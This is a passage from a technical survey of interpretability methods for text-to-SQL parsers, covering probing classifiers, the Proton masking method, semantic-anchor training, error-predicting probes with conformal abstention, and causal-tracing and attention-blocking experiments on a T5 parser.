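Suppose two probes both reach 0.90 on the real task, but one reaches 0.85 on the control task and the other 0.55. The first has a selectivity of only 0.05, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, one layer had slightly lower part-of-speech accuracy than another but much higher selectivity, so it was unclear which layer represented parts of speech better. For a parser, a researcher could give random labels to column names. Spider's test databases don't appear in its training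 data, so this would work only for names such as `id` and `name` that occur in many databases.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it does. They asked how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender divides the labels into blocks and trains a new probe after each block, using everything sent so far. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

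L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ( labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states )

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Take 1,000 columns with yes-or-no labels. The first 100 labels cost 100 bits. If a probe trained on those gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 cost 137 bits, for a total of 237. With another model, the probe might give a probability of 0.6 for the next 400 labels and reach 0.9 only for the last 500. The total is then 471 bits. The two final probes could be equally accurate, but the information is easier to extract from the first model.

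Belinkov (2022) argued in the review *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the hidden states correlate with a property, and researchers have to choose that property in advance. Later work has focused more on changing the hidden states. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) alters them as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen property, so researchers can see whether the model's output changes too. Text-to-SQL researchers have also added statistical guarantees to probes that predict errors.

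### Names and relations in a T5 parser

Shao and Nakashole trained two kinds of probe on the encoder of their T5-large parser, using Spider's training set, and tested them on Spider's development set. One kind was a randomly initialized decoder with the same architecture as T5's own, trained to reconstruct the name of a table or column from the hidden states of all the name's tokens.

The other kind predicted how two items were related. The items could be tables, columns or question words. The possible relations included a question word that exactly matches a table's name, two columns in the same table, and no special relation. The probe received the two items' vectors, e₁ and e₂, and their product, number by number:

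[ e₁ ; e₂ ; e₁ ∗ e₂ ]

Shao and Nakashole tried both logistic regression and a classifier with two layers. They compared the parser with the pretrained T5 from which it was made and with a T5 that had random weights:

| Model | Names rebuilt exactly | Relations, logistic regression | Relations, two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on Spider | 0.965 | 0.811 | 0.860 |
| Pretrained only | 0.971 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
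| Random weights | 0.492 | 0.284 | 0.310 |

The results from the random model show that the probes alone could not account for all of the probing performance. However, a large decoder still rebuilt almost half of the names from the random model's vectors, so a probe's score should not be compared with zero.

Tuning added little, slightly lowering the score for names and raising the score for relations by about two points with either classifier. With logistic regression, the tuned model scores 0.527 higher than the random one, and the pretrained model already achieves 0.509 of that gain, or 97%. Most of what these probes find was therefore present before tuning. Shao and Nakashole concluded that tuning improves how well the model represents relations, and that pretrained T5 already has some ability to handle structured text.

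The similarity is partly due to prefix-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone. Full training on Spider could have changed the hidden states more.

The probes also did not test for the information a parser needs most, which is whether the query needs a given column. Whether two columns share a table is the same for every question about a database, and an exact match depends only on spelling. The attention weights in the same parser did distinguish relevant columns from irrelevant ones, so tuning may have changed how the model encodes relevance more than how it encodes the relations in the table. Probing the tuned and pretrained models for relevance would test this.

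It would also be useful to probe T5's pretrained embeddings before any layer has processed them. If a probe could detect matching names from the embeddings alone, its success at the top of the encoder would show only that the layers had preserved the spelling. A comparison with a randomly initialized model can't test this, because that model's embeddings aren't pretrained either.

### Proton: a probe with no trained parameters

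Wang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *PROTON*, avoided the problem of what a probe learns by not training one. Their method, Proton, runs a language model on the question and schema, then masks one question word and runs it again. The link between word i and schema item j is the distance that the item's vector moves:

f(i, j) = ‖ hⱼ − hⱼ∖ᵢ ‖

where hⱼ∖ᵢ is the vector of item j with word i masked. This resembles leave-one-out, but it measures a change in a hidden state instead of the output. The car question takes twelve runs, one for the full question and one for each of its eleven words.

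Proton rescales the distances for each question so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, then keeps the pairs whose rescaled distance is above a threshold. Because the largest distance always becomes 1, Proton produces at least one link for every question, even when the question has nothing to do with the database.

The full version uses Poincaré distance, which comes from a geometry in which space expands rapidly away from the center. Wang and colleagues expected it to suit the hierarchies in language better than ordinary distance. Proton first shrinks each vector to a length below 1:

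h̃ = tanh(‖h‖) · h / ‖h‖

The distance between two shrunken vectors a and b is then

d(a, b) = 2 · artanh( ‖ (−a) ⊕ b ‖ )

The symbol ⊕ stands for Möbius addition, this geometry's version of adding vectors:

a ⊕ b = [ (1 + 2a·b + ‖b‖²) a + (1 − ‖a‖²) b ] / (1 + 2a·b + ‖a‖²‖b‖²)

Poincaré distance gives more weight to changes in a vector's direction than to changes in its length. Stretching the vector (2, 0) to (3, 0) and rotating (2, 0) by 29 degrees both move it an ordinary distance of 1, but the Poincaré distance is 2 for the stretch and 5.2 for the rotation.

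Wang and colleagues supplied the links to RAT-SQL and LGESQL, two parsers that take a graph of links between words and schema items as part of their input. They normally get this graph by string matching. The table shows the percentage of correct queries, judged by comparing their form with the correct query. SYN is a version of Spider's development set that replaces words from the schema with synonyms:

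| Parser and language model | Links from Proton | Spider | SYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL, Grappa | None | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| RAT-SQL, Grappa | Ordinary distance | 72.6 | 61.4 |
| RAT-SQL, Grappa | Poincaré distance | 73.1 | 62.6 |
| LGESQL, RoBERTa | None | 71.7 | 54.1 |
| LGESQL, RoBERTa | Ordinary distance | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| LGESQL, RoBERTa | Poincaré distance | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| LGESQL, ELECTRA | None | 75.3 | 64.6 |
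| LGESQL, ELECTRA | Ordinary distance | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| LGESQL, ELECTRA | Poincaré distance | 76.3 | 65.6 |

The gains are larger on SYN for two of the three parsers, as expected if the language model's vectors link words that string matching misses. One SYN question asks for the "category" and weight of the youngest pet. LGESQL chose the column `Pet_age`, but with Proton's links it correctly chose `PetType`. String matching can also find false links, such as one between "average" in a question about stadium capacities and a column called `average`, a mistake Proton did not make.

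Most of the improvement came from the masking procedure. Poincaré distance added 0.2 to 1.2 points to the results in the table. Each set has 1,034 questions, so the smallest gains amount to two or three questions. Its advantage is consistent, though, and also appeared on a third set, whose questions require outside knowledge.

The parser with ELECTRA gained only one point on SYN, while the parser with Grappa gained 13.5. The ELECTRA parser may already have extracted much of the same information from its hidden states. These scores cannot confirm that, because they measure how useful the links are as an extra input. They also do not show why a vector changed. Masking "before" might change the vector for `year` because the word's meaning is lost, or because any gap in the sentence disturbs nearby vectors.

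### Training inner layers to produce schema items

A different approach is to build the parser so that its inner layers are easier to interpret. Nie and colleagues trained a parser on two extra tasks based on what they called semantic anchors. In SQL, these are the tables and columns in the query. In SPARQL, they include the entities and relations. One task lists the anchors, and the other puts them in their final positions with everything else blank. For the car query, the two targets would be:

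```
horsepower <SEP> cars_data <SEP> year
_ _ _ horsepower _ _ cars_data _ year _ _
```

Each task reads a mixture of the hidden states from all the decoder layers except the last. With N decoder layers, the mixture is

H = Σᵢ ( aᵢ + 1/(N − 1) ) · Hᵢ

where Hᵢ holds the hidden states of layer i and the learned weights aᵢ add up to 1. The second term gives every inner layer a fixed minimum. Nie and colleagues used T5-base and BART-base, an encoder-decoder model with six decoder layers. With five inner layers, the weights in the mixture add up to 2, and each layer has at least 0.2, or 10% of the total. No layer can have more than 60%.

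They tested three kinds of logical form. Lambda-DCS is a compact relative of the lambda calculus. The table gives execution accuracy for BART-base and the number of queries with irrelevant or unfaithful schema items, before and after the extra training:

| Dataset | Logical form | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Faulty queries before | Faulty queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | Lambda-DCS | 80.7% | 82.4% | 294 | 278 |
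| KQA Pro | SPARQL | 89.7% | 91.7% | 949 | 855 |
| WikiSQL | SQL | 83.6% | 84.8% | 372 | 334 |

T5-base also improved on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 1.0 points. When Nie and colleagues trained BART-base on the same tasks at its top layer only, accuracy was 0.6 to 1.2 points lower than with the inner layers, so some of the gain came from using the inner layers.

The learned weights favored lower layers for listing the anchors and higher layers for positioning them. A person might also work in this order, finding the items before arranging them. But these layers had been given these tasks, so an ordinary parser might not divide the work this way.

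Nie and colleagues also converted individual layers' hidden states into words, a technique related to the logit lens (described in the section on components inside small text-to-SQL models). Their example is the Overnight question "what player had the same amount of blocks this season as kobe bryant?", whose anchors are the player type, the number of blocks and Kobe Bryant. For the listing task, the first decoder layer produced most of the question. The third produced "player player num points points blocks kobe bryant", which contains all the anchors but also "points", a statistic the question doesn't mention. The fifth layer's output contained "blocks" five times and reduced "kobe" to "k k".

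Nie and colleagues found that lower layers produced words close to the question and higher layers produced words closer to the logical form. They suggested that stray words such as "points" could indicate errors. The example fits their description of the lower layers better than that of the higher ones, since the third layer's list was better than the fifth's. Each layer also contributed only part of the mixture during training, so its output alone may understate the information it contains.

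There is little evidence on logical forms other than SQL. The SPARQL results consist of accuracy, error counts and layer weights, and the only published inner-layer output is one lambda-DCS example. None of the probing studies described so far tested AMR, which represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph, or COGS, a dataset that tests parsers on new combinations of familiar words and structures. Findings from SQL may not apply to either, because neither task gives the parser a database schema to link to.

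### Finding the token where an answer goes wrong

Probes can also look for signs that a parser is about to make a mistake. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, trained the language model DeepSeek-7B to list the tables and columns that a question needs. A separate model then writes the SQL. They called the first wrong token in a list a branching point. To find any later ones, they replaced the wrong token with the correct one and let the model continue. More than 90% of the wrong lists had only one or two branching points.

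The model's probabilities were little help, because they were close to 1 for both right and wrong tokens. For each layer of the model, Chen and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer classifier on the hidden states to predict whether the current token was a branching point. They used about 10% of the training questions and kept the five classifiers with the highest AUC on held-out data. Those five had an average AUC of 0.972 for tables and 0.967 for columns on BIRD, and 0.984 and 0.969 on Spider's development set.

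Conformal prediction turns the classifiers' probabilities into decisions. For each held-out token, it computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With 99 held-out tokens and an error level α of 0.1, the threshold ε is the 90th smallest of these values. For a new token, the classifier keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.6, it keeps both labels for a token with a 45% chance of being a branching point. The system then combines the labels from the five classifiers and stops if "branching point" is among the results.

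The table shows how this affected the lists, in percent. A justified stop prevents a wrong list, while an unnecessary one blocks a list that would have been right:

| Dataset | Items | Right without stopping | Right with stopping | Justified stops | Unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Tables | 79.70 | 98.89 | 19.10 | 12.77 |
| BIRD | Columns | 75.32 | 97.38 | 22.01 | 13.53 |
| Spider | Tables | 93.71 | 99.86 | 6.51 | 5.27 |
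| Spider | Columns | 88.98 | 97.73 | 8.75 | 7.46 |

On BIRD, the system caught about 94% of the wrong lists of tables, but four in ten of its stops were unnecessary. The accuracy with stopping, which is meant to cover only the questions the system answered, looks slightly too high. Without stopping, 24.68% of the column lists on BIRD were wrong. Stopping prevented errors on 22.01% of all questions. That leaves errors on 2.67% of all questions, or 4.1% of those answered, so the accuracy should be about 95.9%.

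Stopping is more useful if someone can correct the mistake. With human feedback at each flagged point, the model listed exactly the right tables for 96.9% of BIRD questions and the right columns for 96.0%. A DeepSeek-7B parser given these lists reached an execution accuracy of 64.7%, compared with 66.2% with perfect lists and 55.8% for the best earlier system using the same model. Ten students with no SQL experience mostly answered correctly when the system asked whether a table or column was relevant, though their accuracy on columns fell to 89% for the hardest questions.

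Conformal prediction guarantees that each classifier's set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, and that the combined set does so at least 80% of the time. These rates are averages over all tokens and hold only if new questions resemble the held-out ones. Branching points are rare, since at least three quarters of the lists contain none and most of the others contain one or two. A classifier that called every token normal could therefore meet the guarantee and miss every error. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence by also measuring the share of branching points that the system detected, which was consistently above the guaranteed level.

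### Questions that the database cannot answer

In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether a question had a single valid SQL query. They kept Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B fixed and trained a separate probe for each dataset. Each probe was a four-layer network with its own attention and 19 million parameters. The average F1 over four datasets was 88.5% with Llama and 88.8% with Qwen, but one of those datasets tests reading comprehension and does not involve SQL.

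Further tests on TriageSQL, a text-to-SQL dataset, show why controls matter. With Qwen's middle layer, the full probe had an F1 of 87.1%, but a linear probe had only 70.4%. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about half of the test questions were in the positive class, so a probe that put every question in that class would have an F1 of about 67%, only about 3 points below the linear probe.

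Ren and colleagues concluded that the signal is complex and strongest in the middle layers, but the results by layer only weakly support the claim about the middle layers. The full probe's F1 was 85.4% on the first layer, 87.1% on the middle one and 86.5% on the last. With 300 test questions, these differences could be due to chance. Little comparison between the question and the schema can have happened by the first layer, so the probe's own attention may be making the comparison. If so, the probe's score there shows that the input contains the answer, which is a much weaker finding than that the language model has computed it.

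Averaging over a long schema can hide a mismatch in one column, so the linear probe's failure does not prove that the model lacks the information. SAPLMA, an earlier supervised probe, reached 82.6% on the same dataset and model. Running the full probe on a model with random weights, or on the embeddings alone, would show how much of its success comes from the language model.

Even if a model represents whether it can answer a question, it may still answer when it can't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes this gap between internal information and behavior in language models generally.

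### The cause of an error or a sign of difficulty

A probe that predicts errors with a high AUC may be detecting what goes wrong inside the parser. It may also be detecting something that makes mistakes more likely, such as an ambiguous question, a long schema or an abbreviated column name.

Part of the AUC for branching points could come from a token's position in its name. The model can choose only tokens that occur in the names of tables or columns, and once it has started a name, the rest is often fixed. Suppose every name has three tokens and all errors occur on the first. A rule that flagged every first token, without using the hidden states, would have an AUC of about 0.83. Real errors can occur later, such as when a model has written `car_` and must choose between `car_makers` and `car_names`. A fair test would compare right and wrong tokens at points where the model had a similar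 choice.

Chen and colleagues also found that stops for tables and stops for columns often occurred on the same questions. They reasoned that a model unsure about a table will also struggle with its columns. That is plausible, but the same overlap would appear if the classifiers were responding to the general difficulty of the question.

The LatentRefusal probe's mistakes support the same conclusion. It sometimes missed columns that were close in meaning but wrong, such as `revenue` in place of `gross_profit`. A parser that chooses `hp` instead of `horsepower` makes a similar error. A probe that detects only obvious mismatches between question and schema would miss this error but could still do well on average.

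A classifier without access to hidden states would be a useful baseline. In *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL*, Hasson and Guo (2025) predict which parts of a finished query are wrong from features such as invalid names, mismatched data types and likely typing errors. If features like these predicted branching points as well as the hidden states did, researchers would learn little from the probe about the parser's internal processing.

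The labels limit what any of these probes can detect. In one of Chen and colleagues' BIRD examples, the question asks for a race, which could mean its name or its identification number. The benchmark accepts only one, so a probe learns to treat the other as an error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such labels on systems that decline to answer when a parser's repeated attempts disagree. The permitted risk of a wrong answer was set at 10%, but SQL experts judged the actual risk to be 20.0% for one parser and 17.2% for another. The study did not test probes, but a probe calibrated on the same kind of labels would have the same problem.

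Testing for a cause requires changing the hidden state. If altering only the part of a vector that the classifier relies on made the parser choose the right column, that part would be involved in the error. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the wrong token with the correct one, which shows where a list goes wrong but not why.

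## Changing hidden states and attention to test what the parser uses

A probe can find information that the parser never uses, so Shao and Nakashole also corrupted and restored vectors inside their T5-large parser while it ran, blocked attention between parts of the input, and measured the effect on the output.

### Corrupting and restoring vectors

Suppose the parser has written `SELECT avg(horsepower) FROM cars_data WHERE` and the next token should be `year`. Corrupting a vector means overwriting it with something uninformative, here zeros. Zeroing the embeddings of the eleven question words removes the question from the whole model. If their final hidden states, which the encoder passes to the decoder, are zeroed instead, only the information still held at those eleven positions is lost, and any information the encoder has already copied from the question into the vector for `year` remains.

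Restoring a vector tests the opposite. The procedure, called causal tracing, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which used it to find the hidden states behind a language model's factual predictions. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal input, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher corrupts the question's embeddings, and the probability of `year` falls.
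3. In the restored run, the question stays corrupted, but one hidden state, such as that of the column `year` at layer 10, gets its saved value back. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) expresses the result as the share of the lost probability that the restored state recovers:

recovery = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

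If the three probabilities of `year` were 0.90 (clean), 0.10 (corrupted) and 0.74 (restored), the column's vector would recover 0.64 / 0.80, or 80%.

Causal tracing normally corrupts embeddings by adding random noise. Shao and Nakashole used zeros because noise left T5's prediction unchanged in most cases.

The researchers measured the parser's confidence, the probability it gave to the correct token, and used the lowest probability when a name had several tokens. In every measurement, the earlier part of the query was correct. They included only tokens that the undisturbed parser predicted correctly, which left 1,436 of 2,002 columns. Without interference, the parser's average confidence in columns was 0.99.

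In the table, the target column is the one the parser should write next. The last column of figures comes from runs in which the question's embeddings were zero and one part of the input got its clean final states back:

| Part of the input | Embeddings zeroed: columns | Embeddings zeroed: syntax | Final states zeroed: columns | Final states zeroed: syntax | Final states restored: columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
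| Question | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Whole schema | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Target column | 0.39 | – | 0.52 | – | 0.68 |
| Rest of the schema | 0.90 | – | 0.98 | – | 0.10 |
| Everything | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Without the question, the parser's confidence in columns falls to 0.25. Zeroing the question's final states after the encoder has processed it leaves that confidence at 0.91, so most of what the decoder needs to choose a column is available outside the question's positions by the end of the encoder. The same zeroing lowers confidence in syntax tokens to 0.43, so the decoder still depends on the question's positions for keywords and operators.

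The target column's vector matters most for choosing that column. Zeroing its final state does almost as much damage as zeroing the whole schema, and restoring it alone brings confidence back to 0.68. Zeroing the rest of the schema instead leaves confidence at 0.98. Shao and Nakashole call the schema vectors "ego-centric", meaning that each mainly holds information about its own column or table.

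The figure of 0.98 probably understates how much the other columns matter, because zeroing them also removes the target's competitors. Choosing `year` is easier when `horsepower` and `weight` are blank. In a separate count, corrupting the rest of the schema spoiled 103 correct column predictions, so the other columns do matter, but it also corrected 66 wrong ones.

Two of the results from restoring states are lower than expected. Restoring every final state should reproduce the clean run, but it gives 0.94 instead of 0.99. Restoring the rest of the schema gives 0.10, which is lower than the 0.25 with nothing restored. This may be because these runs covered only the cases that corruption had spoiled, which would make their starting point lower than 0.25. Whether or not that is the reason, restoring the target column's vector recovers more than half of the loss.

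Shao and Nakashole also traced individual queries layer by layer. In one, the parser had written `SELECT song_name FROM singer WHERE` and the next token was `age`. Restoring the vector for `age` at any layer recovered the prediction, while restoring almost any other state did not. They took this as evidence that the vector retains the text of the name. But they had corrupted only the question, so in the lowest layers the clean and corrupted vectors for `age` can differ only by what a layer or two of attention to the question has added. The example suggests that the encoder marks some columns as relevant very early, perhaps by matching words.

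A single causal trace is weak evidence, however. Names with several tokens were usually harder to recover from one hidden state. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that patterns in causal traces of factual predictions were less stable than the original work had reported.

### Two ways to block attention

Zeroing a vector hides it from every position that could attend to it. Blocking attention is more selective because it cuts only the link between two groups of positions. For example, a researcher can stop `year` from attending to the question in the encoder but still let the decoder attend to both.

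Shao and Nakashole blocked attention in two ways. In the "weights" setting, they set the attention weights of the blocked positions, B, to zero and left the others alone:

α′ᵢⱼ = 0 if j is in B, and αᵢⱼ otherwise

In the "logits" setting, they changed the scores sᵢⱼ to −∞ before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. The remaining weights then grow so that they still add up to 1:

α′ᵢⱼ = 0 if j is in B, and αᵢⱼ / (1 − Σ_{k ∈ B} αᵢₖ) otherwise

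Head 8 in the last encoder layer, where relevant columns give 0.73 of their attention to the question and irrelevant ones give 0.06, shows the difference. If a researcher blocks the question, the weights become:

| Column | Setting | To the question | To the rest of the schema | Total of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Weights | 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Relevant | Logits | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
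| Irrelevant | Weights | 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant | Logits | 0 | 0.65 | 1 |

Both settings change more than the head's access to the question. In the weights setting, the softmax is computed with the question included, so the relevant column ends up with a much smaller total attention weight than the irrelevant one. Later layers could use this difference to tell the columns apart, even though the head passed on nothing from the question itself. The logits setting removes the difference, but it makes the head pass on a lot of schema information that it would normally leave out.

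### Two routes from the question to a column

Information from the question can affect the choice of a column in two ways. The column's vector can take it in through the encoder's self-attention, or the decoder can get it directly through cross-attention. Shao and Nakashole blocked each route in all layers, then both together:

| Blocked link | Columns, weights | Columns, logits | Syntax, weights | Syntax, logits |
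|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, schema to question | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Encoder, question to schema | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Decoder to question | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Decoder to schema | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Decoder to target column | 0.38 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Encoder, schema to question, and decoder to question | 0.64 | 0.30 | – | – |

In the weights setting, blocking either route alone lowers confidence by about 0.08. If the routes contributed independently, blocking both would lower it by about 0.17, but the drop is 0.35. In the logits setting, the separate drops add up to 0.38, while the drop from blocking both is 0.69. Each route can therefore partly replace the other, which Shao and Nakashole call duplicative robustness. Leave-one-out has the same problem with repeated words, because the remaining copy can partly replace the one removed.

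How well the parser works without the encoder route is less certain, because confidence is 0.91 in one setting and 0.69 in the other. Shao and Nakashole attribute the difference to a "blocking effect". A high weight on the question brings in its information and also keeps other positions out, so spreading that weight over the other positions does harm. The gap in totals suggests another reason, that the weights setting may leave some evidence of relevance in place.

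In the restoration experiment, confidence was only 0.57 when the decoder received clean vectors for the question but the columns had been encoded with the question zeroed. That is closer to the logits figure, although the zeroed words may also have disturbed the columns. The evidence for redundancy is good in both settings, but only the weights setting supports the claim that the encoder route is nearly dispensable.

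The layers are also partly redundant. In the logits setting, blocking the encoder route in layers 0 to 11 left confidence at 0.98, and blocking it in layers 12 to 23 left it at 0.84. The two losses add up to 0.16, about half of the 0.30 lost when all layers were blocked. The route matters more in the higher layers, but the lower layers can apparently compensate in part when it is blocked there.

Testing one component at a time will therefore tend to underestimate each component's importance. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes similar redundancy in how language models recall facts. Yan, Wei and colleagues, in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, propose a systematic search for the groups of components that matter most together. This method would suit a parser with two routes.

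Blocking can also miss indirect paths. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) warns that information may have moved between two positions in layers below the blocked ones. Blocking all the layers, as Shao and Nakashole did, prevents that, but the question could still reach a column through a third position, such as a separator between tables. This may partly explain why confidence stayed at 0.64 with both routes blocked in the weights setting, well above the 0.25 when the question is missing entirely.

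The decoder's link to the target column has no such substitute unless the question contains the column's name. When that link was blocked in the weights setting, average confidence was 0.52 for the 791 columns whose names matched the question exactly, 0.25 for the 443 with a partial match and 0.20 for the 202 with no match. The decoder can probably copy a name like `horsepower` from the question, but it has to get `year` from the schema.

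### From single tokens to whole queries

The same interventions do far more damage when the parser has to write a complete query. The table gives execution accuracy on Spider's development set, where the undisturbed parser got 68.1% of queries right:

| Blocked link | Layers | Weights | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, schema to question | 0–11 | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| Encoder, schema to question | 12–23 | 61.4% | 43.6% |
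| Encoder, schema to question | All | 53.9% | 23.7% |
| Decoder to question | All | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Decoder to schema | All | 0.1% | 6.4% |

Blocking the decoder's attention to the question left confidence at 0.91 for columns and 0.85 for syntax tokens, but only about one query in ten was still right. This is partly because every token in a query must be right, so the probabilities for each token multiply. The car query has seven syntax tokens, two columns, a table and a value. If we leave out the value and use the average confidence for each type (0.98 for tables), the probability of getting every other token right is 0.85⁷ × 0.91² × 0.98, or about 0.26. Only 68% of queries were right before attention was blocked, so we would expect an accuracy of about 18% for queries of this length.

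The actual figure is lower still, partly because the token test always supplied the correct earlier tokens. When the parser writes the whole query, a mistake stays in the text and affects everything after it. If the parser leaves out `avg(`, the rest of the query may be well formed, but the result will be wrong.

A parser's average confidence in syntax tokens can also stay high when it gets the few that determine the answer wrong. Nearly every query contains `FROM`, and a parser can often place it without using the question, but `avg` is harder to guess. When Shao and Nakashole disturbed the encoder's self-attention, `from` became wrong in 263 of 1,196 places (22%), while `avg` became wrong in 63 of 65 (97%).

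For these reasons, the token scores are better for comparing routes, and the query scores are better for judging whether the parser could work without a given route. The parser can work without the encoder route in the lower half of the encoder, since blocking it there lowers accuracy by less than two points in either setting. Shao and Nakashole suggest that engineers could remove some of these connections to make the model smaller.

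### What goes wrong when the decoder loses a link

Shao and Nakashole examined 50 queries for each of several interventions and classified the parser's errors by hand. A query could have more than one error.

When the decoder's attention to the question was blocked, the most common errors were a missing or wrong aggregation function such as `avg` (31) and a missing or wrong condition or ordering (21). The car query might become `SELECT horsepower FROM cars_data`, which is valid SQL with real table and column names but ignores most of the question. None of the 50 queries contained an invented name or a syntax error.

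When attention to the schema was blocked, 46 of the parser's errors were invented table or column names, only 12 were syntax errors, and none were missing functions or conditions. The parser still seemed able to produce the right operations for the query, but not the right table and column names.

Shao and Nakashole concluded that the decoder predicts syntax from the question and selects names from the schema, and that the two abilities work independently. The contrast is strong for such a small sample. The query's structure survived, which is more informative than the invented names. Those names alone would show little, because a decoder that cannot attend to the schema has no other source for most of the correct ones.

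The decoder's middle layers seem to matter most for taking in the question, and its highest layers for selecting names. In the weights setting, blocking the decoder's access to the question in layers 0–11, 6–17 and 12–23 left accuracy at 54.1%, 29.5% and 42.6%, respectively. Blocking its access to the schema in the same layers left accuracy at 34.7%, 38.0% and 0.7%.

### SQL that turns into English

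The decoder also attends to the SQL it has already written. Shao and Nakashole blocked this self-attention in three overlapping ranges of layers and again examined 50 queries for each. The table groups their error labels:

| Layers blocked | Execution accuracy | Brackets, quotes, spelling and endings | Missing or misplaced clauses and operators | English phrases, wrong names or wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
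| 0–11 | 3.3% | 55 | 15 | 1 |
| 6–17 | 8.4% | 27 | 19 | 2 |
| 12–23 | 21.6% | 0 | 24 | 26 |

Blocking the lowest layers mostly produced unpaired brackets or quotation marks and misspelled keywords. Blocking the highest layers produced none of these. Instead, 21 of the errors were English phrases in place of SQL, or text values without quotation marks. The parser's version of the car query was:

```
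SELECT avg(horsepower) FROM cars_data WHERE year prior 1980
```

Another query ended with `HAVING COUNT(*) less than 3`, and a third had `FROM cartoon arranged alphabetically` where it needed `ORDER BY title`. The questions used different words ("before", "fewer than" and "in alphabetical order"), so the parser was not simply copying them. It had kept the right meaning in the right place but written it in English instead of SQL.

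Shao and Nakashole took this as a sign that the model already connects the meanings of SQL and English in the lower layers. They also concluded that low layers concentrate on syntax and high layers on selecting names. The error counts support the claim about low layers better than the claim about high layers, since blocking the high layers led to only four wrong names. The drop to 0.7% when the high layers could not attend to the schema is better evidence that they select names.

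Another possible explanation for the English phrases is that blocking all self-attention in the high layers also blocks the extra entries that prefix-tuning added there to teach T5 SQL. Without them, those layers may have partly gone back to producing ordinary English. Such entries help with SQL, since blocking the ones in the decoder's cross-attention lowered confidence in syntax tokens to 0.83. Blocking only the entries in the high layers' self-attention would show whether losing them is enough to produce the English phrases. If it is, the result is better evidence about prefix-tuning than about how parsers in general build a query.

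### Unnatural states

Vectors of zeros, like the altered inputs in feature attribution, never occurred in the parser's training, so its confidence may fall partly because the input is strange and not just because information is lost. Random noise did not change most predictions, so the results depend on the kind of corruption, which adds to the uncertainty. *Weight Patching* (2026) lists the design of the corruption, the choice of output measure and the rules for interpreting it among the known influences on such experiments.

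Interventions can also disrupt text generation. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) changed hidden states in language models and sometimes got nonsensical symbols at the point of the change, followed by largely coherent text. The paper suggests that the change had briefly pushed the hidden state outside its usual range. Some of the misspelled keywords and unpaired brackets in the SQL experiments could have a similar cause. If so, these errors would not show that the low layers specialize in spelling and brackets.

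A more natural test replaces a vector with one from another real question. A researcher could run the parser on the car question and on "What is the average weight for all cars produced before 1980?", then copy one hidden state from the second run into the first after the parser has written `SELECT avg(`. If the output changed from `horsepower` to `weight`, that state would carry information the parser uses to choose between the two columns. The combination of states would still be artificial, even though each came from a real question.

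### Evidence from decoder-only models

Shao and Nakashole tested one T5 model on one dataset, and as of late 2026 nobody seems to have directly repeated their experiments on a decoder-only parser. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) intervene in decoder-only models that write SQL, but their aim is to find the smallest set of components that can do the task.

The closest comparable study is *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that answer questions from a table in the prompt without writing SQL. The study divided the layers of five models into quarters and set all attention weights to the table to zero in one quarter at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered performance by 44 to 65 points. In the Llama family, blocking the last quarter had much less effect. TAMA, one of these models, lost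 58.8 points with the first quarter blocked and 6.5 with the last. In the Qwen family, performance dropped sharply whichever quarter was blocked.

The low layers look much more important here than in T5's encoder, but the intervention was also broader because it stopped the table's own tokens from attending to one another. When Shao and Nakashole blocked attention within the schema in T5's lower encoder layers, confidence in columns was still 0.96 in the weights setting but only 0.69 in the logits setting. The models, tasks and measures all differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

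The difference between Llama and Qwen suggests that findings from one model may not apply to others. Research on factual recall also supports this. The original causal tracing of GPT emphasized the feed-forward modules in the middle layers, which process each token separately. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention modules contributed more in Qwen-based models.

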